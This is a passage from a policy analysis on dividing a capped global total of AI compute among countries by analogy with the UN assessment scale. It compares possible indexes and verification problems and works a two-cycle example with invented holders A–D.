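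But a ceiling of 22 per cent gives the UN only limited protection, since the United States could still bring it close to collapse. The United States won the present ceiling by withholding money, so lowering it again in response to unpaid dues might encourage other large payers to withhold money too.

A ceiling low enough to prevent such crises would be expensive for everyone else. With a ceiling of 10 per cent, the United States and China would together pay 20 per cent instead of 42. The other members' combined share would grow from 58 to 80 per cent, an average increase of 38 per cent. Japan's rate would rise from 6.930 to almost 9.6 per cent.

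The 20 per cent ceiling that the United States requested in 1997 would now also benefit China, whose rate is 20.004 per cent, though only slightly for now. The change would move about 2 points, or $69 million a year, to the remaining members. The American demands reported in April 2026 were about pensions, senior posts and other UN reforms, not a lower ceiling.

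## What a compute share could be indexed to

A compute share would permit a country to use computing power, whereas a UN assessment rate determines how much it must pay. Even with the same arithmetic, this difference would change the effect of nearly every rule in the UN formula and the ways governments are tempted to distort their data.

### When the share is a permission

The 22 per cent ceiling saves the United States money at the UN, but in a compute regime it would hurt the country more than any other rule. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The ceiling would therefore take about 50 percentage points from the United States. Other holders would compete for those points, whereas no UN member wants the 3.283 points that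 the ceiling shifts.

The floor and the cap for the least developed countries would also work differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. If total compute were capped at that level, a state at the UN's minimum rate of 0.001 per cent would be entitled to the equivalent of 171 chips. The floor would therefore guarantee the smallest states a small amount of compute, whereas at the UN it makes them pay more than their incomes imply.

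The cap of 0.010 per cent keeps Bangladesh's UN dues low, but applied to compute it would limit the country to about 1,700 H100-equivalents. Bangladesh has 0.460 per cent of world income, so dividing compute by income alone would give it about 79,000. A compute regime meant to help the least developed countries would have to drop this cap or turn it into a minimum.

The low per capita income adjustment would have to raise shares instead of cutting them. The simplest way is to change one sign in the UN's formula, where T is the world average income per head and y is the state's own:

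new share = share × (1 + 0.8 × (T − y) / T)

This would raise Bangladesh's share from about 0.44 per cent to about 0.72 per cent on the six-year figures, and the added percentage points would come from states above the threshold. A poor country's share would grow more slowly than its income. If its income per head doubled from 20 to 40 per cent of the threshold, its compute share would rise by about 80 per cent, whereas its UN rate would almost triple.

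The jump at the threshold would remain. A country that crossed the threshold would lose its increase and start giving up points to others, so its share would drop just as its economy reached the world average. Governments near the threshold would still want to look slightly poorer than they are.

If income determined compute shares, countries would want to look richer. Iran and Lebanon asked the Committee on Contributions for exchange rates that made their incomes smaller, but under such a formula both would have defended the market rates they complained about. An overvalued official exchange rate, which now raises a country's UN bill, would raise its compute quota.

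Countries would have the same incentive to exaggerate their populations. A larger population makes a country look poorer per head, which lowers its UN rate and would raise its compute share. The debt deduction would make little sense in a compute formula, because it would take computing power away from indebted countries.

### How far the measures differ

The choice of measure would matter far more than any adjustment to it. This table gives approximate shares in per cent:

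| Measure | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income, 2017–2022 | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Population | 4 | 18 | 78 |
| AI compute delivered since 2022, by location | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| Performance of known AI chip clusters, May 2025 | 75 | 15 | 10 |

The cluster figures come from a separate dataset by Epoch AI. The US Federal Reserve (2026) also uses Epoch's cluster data and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because China's computing infrastructure is opaque and the data cover only verified systems.

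If compute quotas were based on current compute, the United States would get 18 times as much as if they were based on population. By contrast, the disputes at the UN are about settings that shift shares by a few percentage points.

### National income and population

National income is the easiest measure to adopt, because the UN already collects it for every member and experts already review it. If a compute regime used the UN's own figures, a government that inflated its income would also raise its UN dues, but the extra dues would hardly deter it. One point of the UN scale costs about $34.5 million a year, while one per cent of the world's computing capacity equals 171,000 H100s. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so that capacity is worth several billion dollars.

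Income also measures something different from a country's use of AI. Under an income formula, the United States would get about a third of its present share of compute, and many countries would get quotas but have no data centres in which to use them. If the cap were three times present world compute, a 25 per cent share would give the United States slightly more than it has now. With a cap at the present level, it would have to switch off about two thirds of its AI chips.

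Indexing compute shares to national income also creates a feedback loop if AI makes economies grow faster. A country with a large share will have a higher income at the next update, so the formula will give it an even larger share. UN dues are too small a part of any economy to have this effect.

Population is the easiest index to defend as fair, since it treats every person alike. China and India would each get about 18 per cent of the compute. Bangladesh would get about 2 per cent, or some 340,000 H100-equivalents at the present world total. The United States, which has most of the compute and could refuse to join, would get about 4 per cent.

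Governments could exaggerate their populations or delay a census that would lower the figure. But an inflated count should eventually conflict with surveys and school enrolments, and demographers can then revise the estimate. Population also changes slowly, so new population data should cause fewer disputes than new income data, except in disputed territories.

A formula could combine the two measures, as the UN's does in its own way. But neither measure reflects where AI development takes place, and the largest holders of compute would probably insist on one that does.

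### Chips and their computing power

Counting installed AI chips would produce shares much closer to the present distribution, but the parties would first have to agree on a unit.

China received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent of their computing power, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report on Epoch's data. China relies more on weaker chips, partly because of American export controls. Indexing compute shares to the number of chips instead of their computing power would therefore nearly double China's share.

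Computing power can also be measured in more than one way. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, keeping its arithmetic speed within American limits but giving it a lot of memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can move data). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.15 of an H100 each, on a measure designed for training. But an H20 is arguably more powerful than an H100 for inference, which means running finished models, so a measure designed for inference might count each H20 as more than one H100.

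The gap between the two kinds of measure can also change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A unit that seemed fair at signing could be badly out of date three years later, and the parties would have to negotiate a new one. Most of them would know how each unit affected their shares, so they would in effect be bargaining over the shares themselves.

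Verification is more promising at the start of the supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and factories in Taiwan also package nearly all of them. Inspectors could record chips there and follow them to their buyers. Researchers now have to work backwards from company reports and customs records. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers the five largest designers, but chips may take time to come online after delivery. Customs categories are often too broad to isolate AI chips, so OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses processors and servers in general as a proxy.

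Trade records also contradict each other. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

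A compute formula would have to either count or exclude the chips that China obtained in breach of export controls. Excluding them would reduce China's share of world compute from about 12 to 8 per cent, by a rough calculation. Counting them would reward the breach, which the United States would be unlikely to accept, but it would give China a reason to declare chips that it now has strong incentives to hide.

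An advantage of indexing shares to chips would be that a single inventory could both determine a country's next share and let inspectors check its holdings against its current quota. Overstating holdings could then put the country in breach of its quota, and understating them would reduce its next share. With separate inventories, governments could serve their interests by overstating holdings in the one used to set shares and understating them in the one used for inspections.

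A government could still inflate its chip count, and so raise its share, with obsolete chips that it bought cheaply and rarely switched on. To prevent this, inspectors would also have to check whether the chips worked and what they were being used for.

### Electricity and past training

Electricity is easier to measure than chips because a large data centre needs a grid connection or its own power station, and both can be metered. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the main type of AI chip, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

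The distribution would again favour the United States. According to Stanford HAI, it has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and uses more energy for them than any other region. Those totals include data centres that have little to do with AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch's ownership data, puts China's share of AI compute alone at about 11 per cent, measured in gigawatts. It assumes that China's share will reach about 15 per cent by 2031 and that Europe's will be about 5 per cent.

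Indexing compute shares to electricity use would reward waste. If two countries do the same amount of AI computation but one uses older chips that need twice as much power, it would get twice the other's share. A government could also count ordinary web servers or cryptocurrency mining as AI, and an electricity meter wouldn't reveal the difference.

Past training compute is the amount of arithmetic developers have used to train their models. It is the closest measure to what a cap on frontier training would limit, but indexing shares to it would leave most countries with almost nothing. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch's database of notable models.

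The result also depends on how one assigns models to countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) credits each model to the country of its authors' main organisation. Poleg divides a multinational model equally among the countries involved. If an American firm trained a model with a Canadian laboratory, the United States would get all the credit under the first method but only half under Poleg's, with the rest going to Canada. If compute shares depended on these counts, firms might add a partner laboratory just to move part of the credit to another country.

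Inspectors would have to rely largely on developers' own records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technology, methods such as metering on the chip and cryptographic proof of what a training run did are not yet reliable enough for governance. A developer could exaggerate a run or extend it pointlessly to get a larger share. Pointless training would use up electricity and chip time, though, so it would be worthwhile only if compute shares were very valuable.

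### Two traps in counting compute

Installed chips, electricity used for AI and past training all measure compute that a country already has or has used. Indexing shares to any of them creates one problem before the cap takes effect and another afterwards.

Indexing shares to installed chips would encourage a buildup before the cap took effect, which would work against the agreement's aim of limiting compute. If negotiators announced that shares would depend on the chips installed at the end of the following year, governments and firms that expected to be short of quota would buy as many as possible before then.

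This could happen quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, which is short compared with most treaty negotiations. A case from 2025 is also suggestive. The AI Diffusion Rule, an American export regulation, would have limited the computing power that most countries could import. Malaysian companies sped up their purchases of AI hardware from Taiwan before the rule was due to take effect that May, according to the hardware site 3DTested. Some buyers may have been stockpiling for Chinese firms, so the coming limit was probably not the only reason. The United States never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

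Negotiators could set the baseline at a past date, so that nobody could raise their share by building more compute. But world AI compute capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, or about elevenfold every two years. At that rate, a baseline from two years before signing would cover less than a tenth of the compute in existence at signing.

The choice of date would also favour some countries over others. The United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses Epoch's data. American negotiators would therefore want the latest possible date, while almost everyone else would want an earlier one.

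After the cap, the formula stops working. Suppose the cap is C, holder i has a share sᵢ, and every holder uses its full quota. Then holder i has sᵢ × C of compute, and the next update gives it

new share = (sᵢ × C) / C = sᵢ

If shares were indexed to installed compute, new data would reproduce the old shares. A country whose economy had doubled and whose firms badly wanted more compute would look the same as before, because the cap had prevented it from installing more. Averaging over several years, as the UN does, would only delay this. The shares would freeze once the base period no longer included any years before the cap.

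The shares would still move if some holders left quota unused, but holders would then have an incentive to fill their quotas with machines nobody needs. With a cap of 1,000 units, a holder with a 20 per cent share has a quota of 200. If it uses only 150 while the others use all of their 800, its measured share falls to 150 / 950, or 15.8 per cent, so it loses more than four percentage points for leaving quota unused. A holder that secretly exceeded its quota would gain share if the inspectors counted the excess, so the formula would have to ignore anything above the quota.

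National income doesn't have this defect at the UN, because a state's assessment rate doesn't limit its income. A compute formula needs a measure that the compute cap doesn't directly limit. Income and population both qualify, although the cap can still affect income through economic growth. The parties could also try to measure unmet demand by asking firms in each country what they would pay for additional quota, but they would have to make the firms actually pay, since otherwise every firm would claim to want more.

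If the parties wanted to preserve the division of compute at signing, they could write fixed percentages into the treaty. Indexing shares to the compute each party holds would look like regular updating, but it would have nearly the same effect as fixed percentages and would require a large inspection system.

### Where the compute is, who owns it and who uses it

GDP counts income in the country where it is produced, and GNI counts it in the country where the earners live. A data centre could likewise count towards the state where it is located or the state where the company that owns it is based.

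The country where an AI supply chain activity takes place can be different from the country where the firm doing it is headquartered. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the two. It links Swiss companies to nine positions in the supply chain, but production on Swiss territory to only one. It links Vietnamese companies to one position and Vietnamese territory to four.

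A third option is to assign compute to the home state of whoever uses it. Most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI, which introduced a separate dataset on users in September 2026 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A Chinese developer might rent chips in a Malaysian data centre from a company based in Singapore. The compute would be Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use.

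The choice between them would change China's share considerably. According to an estimate in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, China rents about two-fifths of its AI compute in other countries. If the 10 per cent of world compute located in China is the other three-fifths, China uses nearly 17 per cent. This figure is rough, because the estimates come from different sources and may not cover the same chips.

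American export controls offer some evidence of how firms respond to a rule based on location. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, demand rose in neighbouring countries, where operators built data centres to serve Chinese customers remotely. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in the ChinaTalk interview that Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand became the world's third-, fourth- and fifth-largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies.

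An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 depends partly on the customer's nationality. It applies to data centres anywhere abroad that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The rule can also cover chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to such a company.

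The rule also controls chip exports to five other countries by location, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes an exclusion for qualifying firms with American headquarters. The United States thus already bases a single regulation on location, ownership and use. But McGuire pointed out that the rule on rented compute doesn't apply inside the United States, so he expects Chinese firms to move their computing from Johor in Malaysia to northern Virginia.

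Ownership is hard to verify when companies hide it. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China, according to C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation. Inspectors could find Megaspeed's machines more easily than they could establish which state's quota should include them.

Location is the most practical basis for checking compliance, because a large data centre is difficult to hide and only the host government can let inspectors in. But a firm could then escape a tight national quota by renting compute in a country with quota to spare. This may be acceptable if the cap is meant to limit the world's total compute, since the total stays the same, but it would defeat the purpose of a national share meant to limit what one country's developers can do.

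If the formula used income or population, shares could be calculated without attributing data centres to states, though attribution would still be needed to decide whose quota each data centre used up.

### From a state to its firms

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A national quota for the United States would therefore mostly limit these companies, and they would lobby over every version of the formula.

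A treaty could let each government decide how to divide its quota domestically, just as the UN bills member states for dues without specifying which taxpayers must pay. A government could auction its quota or distribute it in proportion to the compute each firm already owned, and might reserve some for universities and public services. Dividing it by existing holdings would recreate both traps within the country. An auction would avoid them but favour firms with the most cash.

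Each government would also have to decide whether to give quota to chip owners or to the developers who rent from them. If only owners received it, cloud companies could decide which developers got to train a model. If developers received it, they would still need to rent suitable chips, but could choose between several owners.

Multinational firms complicate this further. If compute were counted by location, a company like Google could draw on the quotas of many states, and small states with spare quota could compete for its data centres. If it were counted by ownership, a country full of foreign data centres would use almost none of its own quota, and the owners' governments would control how much those data centres could do. A firm could also shift a large amount of compute from one national account to another without moving any machines, by relocating its headquarters or selling its data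 centres to a foreign subsidiary.

The treaty could instead give shares directly to firms. But firms merge, split up and go bankrupt much more often than states do, so the parties would need rules for these events. The United Nations has had to deal with the break-up of a few member states, while an AI treaty might face several corporate restructurings between two updates.

### What existing proposals leave open

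Several published proposals limit each training run instead of the world total, so they don't have to divide compute among countries. The best-developed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superhuman AI. It sets thresholds in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a run, and would enforce them by monitoring chips. A treaty body could adjust the thresholds.

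*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. It puts the absolute limit in MIRI's draft at 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²². A proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁵. The proposals listed under Anthony Aguirre and Andrea Miotti, a co-author of the plan *A Narrow Path*, set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Both would also limit processing speed, Miotti's to 10¹⁹ operations per second and Aguirre's to 10²⁰, or very roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The other four proposals are mainly about verification and leave the thresholds open.

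A limit per run, like a speed limit, applies to everyone and doesn't require countries to divide up a total amount of compute. If the limit rises, it rises for every country, so one country's gain isn't another's loss. But a country with ten times as many data centres can carry out ten times as many permitted runs. A limit per run therefore preserves the present inequality in compute without any party having to defend it as a set of percentage shares.

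Such a limit still requires inspectors to look well beyond the largest data centres. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains, a developer could pool 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each to match the computing power of one site with 100,000. Under national quotas, a state could likewise hide compute in many small sites.

Finke recommends that an agreement limiting compute per run have an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. His proposal addresses the first of the two decisions in a compute regime, how much computing to allow, but not how to divide it among states.

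None of these proposals appears to use the UN scale as a model. This may be because a limit per run has no shares to update. The parties would need an allocation formula only if they capped total compute, perhaps because they worried about the number of AI systems in use or about one country getting too far ahead.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which MIRI's draft also cites, is an older arms control precedent for dividing a capped total. It limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, with no formula for updating that ratio. Japan came to resent its smaller share, demanded parity, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

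## A compute-share formula run through two cycles

This example uses invented figures. Four holders, A, B, C and D, agree to cap their total compute and divide it using a formula that combines two measures. The first is each holder's share of compute in a base year, which never changes and protects those who built early. The second is each holder's share of the four holders' combined income. This share is updated with new data every three years, and the cap doesn't directly limit it. A starts with 70 per cent of the compute, close to the 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 that Epoch AI places in the United States, but the holders don't represent particular countries.

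### The first cycle

The formula is a weighted average, where w is the weight of base-year compute:

share = w × share of base-year compute + (1 − w) × share of income

The holders start with w = 0.5 and adopt a ceiling of 40 per cent. They divide any excess among the other holders in proportion to their shares, as the UN does.

| Per cent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-year compute | 70 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
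| Income | 30 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Weighted share | 50 | 22.5 | 14 | 13.5 |
| Final share, after the ceiling | 40 | 27 | 16.8 | 16.2 |

The ceiling moves 10 points from A to the others, which together held 50, so each one's share rises by a fifth.

Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014) used the same kind of formula in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions* to divide the carbon dioxide that the world can still emit. They averaged each region's share of current emissions with its share of population, and concluded that a blend of the two was the most viable option. A split based only on current emissions would leave developing countries little room to grow. For an even chance of limiting warming to 2 °C, a split based only on population would require North America to cut its emissions by more than 15 per cent a year and Africa by 1.4 per cent.

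### The second cycle

Over the next three years, B's economy grows faster than the others, and its share of income rises by four percentage points. The agreement also lowers the weight of base-year compute to 0.4, on a schedule fixed at signing.

Canada and the United States designed such a schedule for the cod, haddock and yellowtail flounder of Georges Bank, an Atlantic fishing ground that their maritime border crosses. According to the Transboundary Management Guidance Committee's *Development of a Sharing Allocation Proposal for Transboundary Resources* (2002), Canada first wanted past catches to count for only 5 per cent and the current location of the fish for 95. The United States wanted equal weights. They also disagreed about which years to count, because Canada wanted to exclude catches before 1985, the first full year after a court drew the border. The negotiators agreed to use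 catches from 1967 to 1994 and to weight them at 40 per cent in 2003, falling to 10 per cent by 2010.

With the new weight and the new incomes, the compute formula gives:

| Per cent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-year compute | 70 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Income | 28 | 29 | 18 | 25 |
| Weighted share | 44.8 | 25.4 | 14 | 15.8 |
| Final share, after the ceiling | 40 | 27.6 | 15.2 | 17.2 |
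| Change in final share | 0 | +0.6 | −1.6 | +1.0 |

B's income share rose by four points, but its final share rises by only 0.6. Its weighted share rises by 2.9 points, of which 2 come from the higher income at the old weight and 0.9 from the change of weight. However, A's weighted share falls from 50 to 44.8, so only 4.8 points above the ceiling are redistributed, instead of 10. B receives 2.2 of these points, down from 4.5 in the first cycle, and this loss of 2.3 points cancels most of the 2.9-point gain.

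As long as A is at the ceiling, the other three are dividing a fixed 60 per cent between them:

final share = 60 × own weighted share / (100 − A's weighted share)

A's weighted share fell by 5.2 points, but A lost no quota and the others gained none as a group, so B can gain only what C and D lose between them. C does worst, losing 1.6 points although its weighted share is still 14. D gains more than B, even though D's income share is unchanged, because D has the least base-year compute and benefits most when base-year compute counts for less.

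The lower weight even reduces B's final share, which would have been 28.8 per cent if the holders had kept w at 0.5 and only updated the incomes. B loses despite having more income than base-year compute, because C and D benefit more from the change and all three are competing for the same 60 per cent.

The holders could avoid this by leaving A's excess unallocated. B would then gain the full 2.9 points, but the holders would give up a tenth of the permitted compute in the first cycle and about a twentieth in the second.

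If the weight kept falling by 0.1 every cycle and incomes stayed the same, A's share would still be 40 per cent in the third cycle. It would first drop, to 36.4 per cent, in the fourth cycle, nine years after the start.

### Turning shares into quotas

Suppose the first cap is 1,000 units, the amount of compute that existed in the base year. In the second cycle, the holders either raise the cap to 1,500 or lower it to 800.

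| Quota in units | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle, cap of 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 168 | 162 |
| Second cycle, cap of 1,500 | 600 | 414 | 228 | 258 |
| Second cycle, cap of 800 | 320 | 221 | 122 | 137 |

With the higher cap, C's quota grows by 36 per cent even though its share has fallen by more than 9 per cent, and with the lower cap, B's quota shrinks by 18 per cent even though its share has risen. The new shares determine who gains and who loses only if the second cap is between about 943 and 1,104 units. Above that range every holder's quota grows, and below it every holder's quota shrinks.

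The first cap matters even more to A, which had 700 units in the base year and would have to switch off 300. To keep all 700 running with a 40 per cent share, A would need a cap of 1,750. That cap may be easier to concede than it looks, since the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI. But A would have to stop building while the others caught up.

UN totals usually change by much less. For example, Onmanorama (2026) reported that the peacekeeping budget for 2026–2027 is 10 per cent smaller than the previous one. Proposals for AI include both rising and falling caps. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a limit on inference modelled on pollution programmes, whose caps fall every year. Companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later.

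The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* instead recommends a "Plan A" that limits the production of compute and robots but lets it quadruple every year, according to the commentary *Plan A by AI 2040*. Such a cap would grow 64-fold in three years. If C's share fell from 16.8 to 15.2 per cent in that time, its quota would still grow 58-fold. The scenario's American cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 290 times Stanford HAI's estimate of the world's present capacity. The commentator still expects these limits to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A country that expects AI to determine which country is most powerful may care more about a rival's 64-fold increase than about its own 58-fold one.

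Trading would weaken the link between quotas and actual use. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that under Plan A, companies would buy permits at auction and could resell them. If C could buy permits from D, a smaller share would cost C money but wouldn't force it to switch anything off.

The holders could index the cap as well as the shares. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the European Union's AI Act sets a fixed threshold for training compute, which officials can revise but have no formula for revising. Over the past 13 years, the compute used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in a three-year cycle, so a fixed limit that hardly affects anyone at signing could be very strict by the first update.

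### Old data and a fast-growing measure

Income suits a slow formula because it changes slowly. In the last year of a scale, the UN's data are on average 6.75 years old. If B's economy grew by 5 per cent a year and A's by 2 per cent, the ratio between their incomes would change by about 22 per cent in that time.

Now suppose the holders replace income with something that grows much faster, such as the revenue of their AI companies. A's doubles every year and B's trebles. The ratio of B's revenue to A's then grows by half every year, and in 6.75 years it grows by a factor of

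1.5^6.75 = about 15

If the two had equal revenue at the date of the data, the formula would still treat them as equal after B's share of their combined revenue had grown to 94 per cent.

This calculation treats all the data as coming from a single date, whereas the UN averages amounts over several years. When a measure doubles or triples every year, the latest year makes up most of that average. Under the UN's method, the ratio would be wrong by a factor of nine or ten in the last year of the scale, so the shares would still be useless.

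Real holders' growth rates may differ less than this. Epoch AI estimates that the five American companies with the most AI compute increased their share of the world total from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. The ratio of their compute to everyone else's grew by about 23 per cent a year. At that rate, it would quadruple in 6.75 years. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies' share has been falling and was just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Old ownership data would therefore favour China.

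The differences can be larger between firms. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. If firms held the quotas, a formula using five-year-old data might give a leading developer the share it had when it was a small laboratory.

The holders could try to correct for the delay by projecting old data forward, but they would have to agree on growth rates, and these change. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Using the 2023 rate to project the next three years would have overestimated quarterly additions almost 14-fold.

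### Updating every year or every three years

With income as the measure, annual updates would mainly smooth the changes. If the incomes and the weight in the example moved in three equal steps, C's share would fall from 16.8 per cent to 16.3, 15.8 and then 15.2 per cent. With a constant cap of 1,000 units, C would lose about 5 units a year instead of 16 at once, so it could plan its data centres more easily. But C would also start losing units sooner, so it would probably prefer the three-year cycle, while D would prefer annual updates.

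With the fast-growing measure, the age of the data matters more than how often the holders update the shares. The next table shows how far the ratio between A and B would have moved since the date of the data, again treating the data as coming from a single date:

| Age of data at the update | Updates | Error in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.75 years | Every three years | 6.9-fold | 10.3-fold | 15.4-fold |
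| 4.75 years | Every year | 6.9-fold | 6.9-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 1 year | Every three years | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 1 year | Every year | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |

A three-year formula with recent data would be more accurate, even in its last year, than an annual one with data as old as the UN's. But to use such recent data, the holders would have to stop averaging over several years and accept some provisional figures. One unusually good year could then raise a holder's share for three years, and every holder would have a strong reason to move revenue into the year that counted.

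### Which settings each holder would fight over

The next table uses the second cycle's incomes throughout and changes only the weight of base-year compute and the ceiling:

| Weight | Ceiling | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 | 40.0 | 27.6 | 15.2 | 17.2 |
| 0.4 | none | 44.8 | 25.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| 0.4 | 35 | 35.0 | 29.9 | 16.5 | 18.6 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 18.8 | 21.2 |
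| 0.2 | 40 | 36.4 | 27.2 | 16.0 | 20.4 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 40.0 | 30.3 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| 0.6 | none | 53.2 | 23.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |

A would dispute the ceiling, since each point added to the ceiling adds a point to A's share. The weight makes no difference to A unless it falls below about 0.29, where A's weighted share drops under 40 per cent. Above that weight, A also has little reason to dispute its own income figures. Without a ceiling, A would care most about the weight, because each increase of 0.1 would add 4.2 points to its share.

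D would argue hardest over the weight, because lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 would add 3.2 points to D's share and raising it to 0.6 would take away 2.8. C would care mostly about the ceiling, because the weight hardly affects C's share while A is capped.

B wants a lower ceiling, but only down to a point. At 30 per cent, the points taken from A would lift B above the ceiling too, so B would have to pass some of them on to C and D. B's view of the weight depends on whether there is a ceiling. Without one, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers B's share from 25.4 to 23.6 per cent. With a ceiling of 40 per cent, the same change raises B's share from 27.6 to 30.3 per cent, because B receives half of A's larger excess.

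The carbon formulas are simpler in this respect. In Raupach and colleagues' version, which has no ceiling, giving population more weight helps every region whose emissions per person are below the world average and hurts every region above it. *Permit Allocation in Emissions Trading using the Boltzmann Distribution* (2011) proposes a formula with a single adjustable number. Low values favour countries with large populations and low emissions per person, while very high values give all the permits to the few countries that emit the most per person. The paper predicts that the two groups will compete over this number, and each country would know which group it was in.

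Because the formula has two settings, the weight and the ceiling, the holders can trade one for the other. A could support a weight of 0.6 if B accepted a ceiling of 43 per cent. The shares for A, B, C and D would then be 43, 28.7, 14.6 and 13.6 per cent, so A and B would both gain, mostly at D's expense. C and D could make B a better offer with a weight of 0.2 and a ceiling of 30 per cent, which would give B 29.9 per cent and also raise their own shares. But A's share would fall to 30 per cent, and since A has most of the compute, it might refuse to sign.

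## Whether indexation would reduce bargaining over compute

A formula would only slightly reduce the number of items the four holders in the example have to negotiate. They would bargain over two settings, the weight and the ceiling, instead of three shares, since the fourth share is whatever remains. The UN's formula, by contrast, replaces 192 separate percentages with about half a dozen settings. If only the United States and China joined a compute treaty, they would have a single number to settle without a formula, and adding one might give them more to negotiate.

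A formula also rules out some deals. Under open renegotiation, A can ask D for two points without changing B's or C's share. EU governments make such deals over seats in the European Parliament, which no binding formula sets. For 2024–2029, the Parliament proposed 716 seats. The governments then agreed to add two for France and one each for Belgium and Poland, according to Agence Europe's *Agreement in EU Council on European Parliament chamber set at 720 MEPs*. With a formula, France would have had to propose a formula setting that also changed other countries' seats, and some of those countries would have objected.

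### Why politicians tie their own hands

Most research on indexation is about benefits and taxes within one country. By the late 1980s, programmes that made up over a third of the American federal budget had automatic adjustments for inflation. Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, found this puzzling because legislators who index pensions give up the chance to claim credit for raising them in an election year. He studied debates over indexing in six areas, including social security, the minimum wage and dairy price supports. He concluded that politicians often gave up the credit because they cared more about avoiding blame for unpopular decisions. Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, adds that they want to reduce conflict and bind their successors.

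Governments in a compute regime would have the same motives. A minister whose country had lost quota could tell its AI companies that new income data had caused the cut.

When prices rise, indexed pensions give every pensioner more money, and all taxpayers share the cost. But when new data raise one holder's compute share, the other holders together lose exactly as much, and they know who gained. Seats in the US House of Representatives are a closer parallel than pensions, because every state wants more seats and the total is fixed.

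### The House of Representatives

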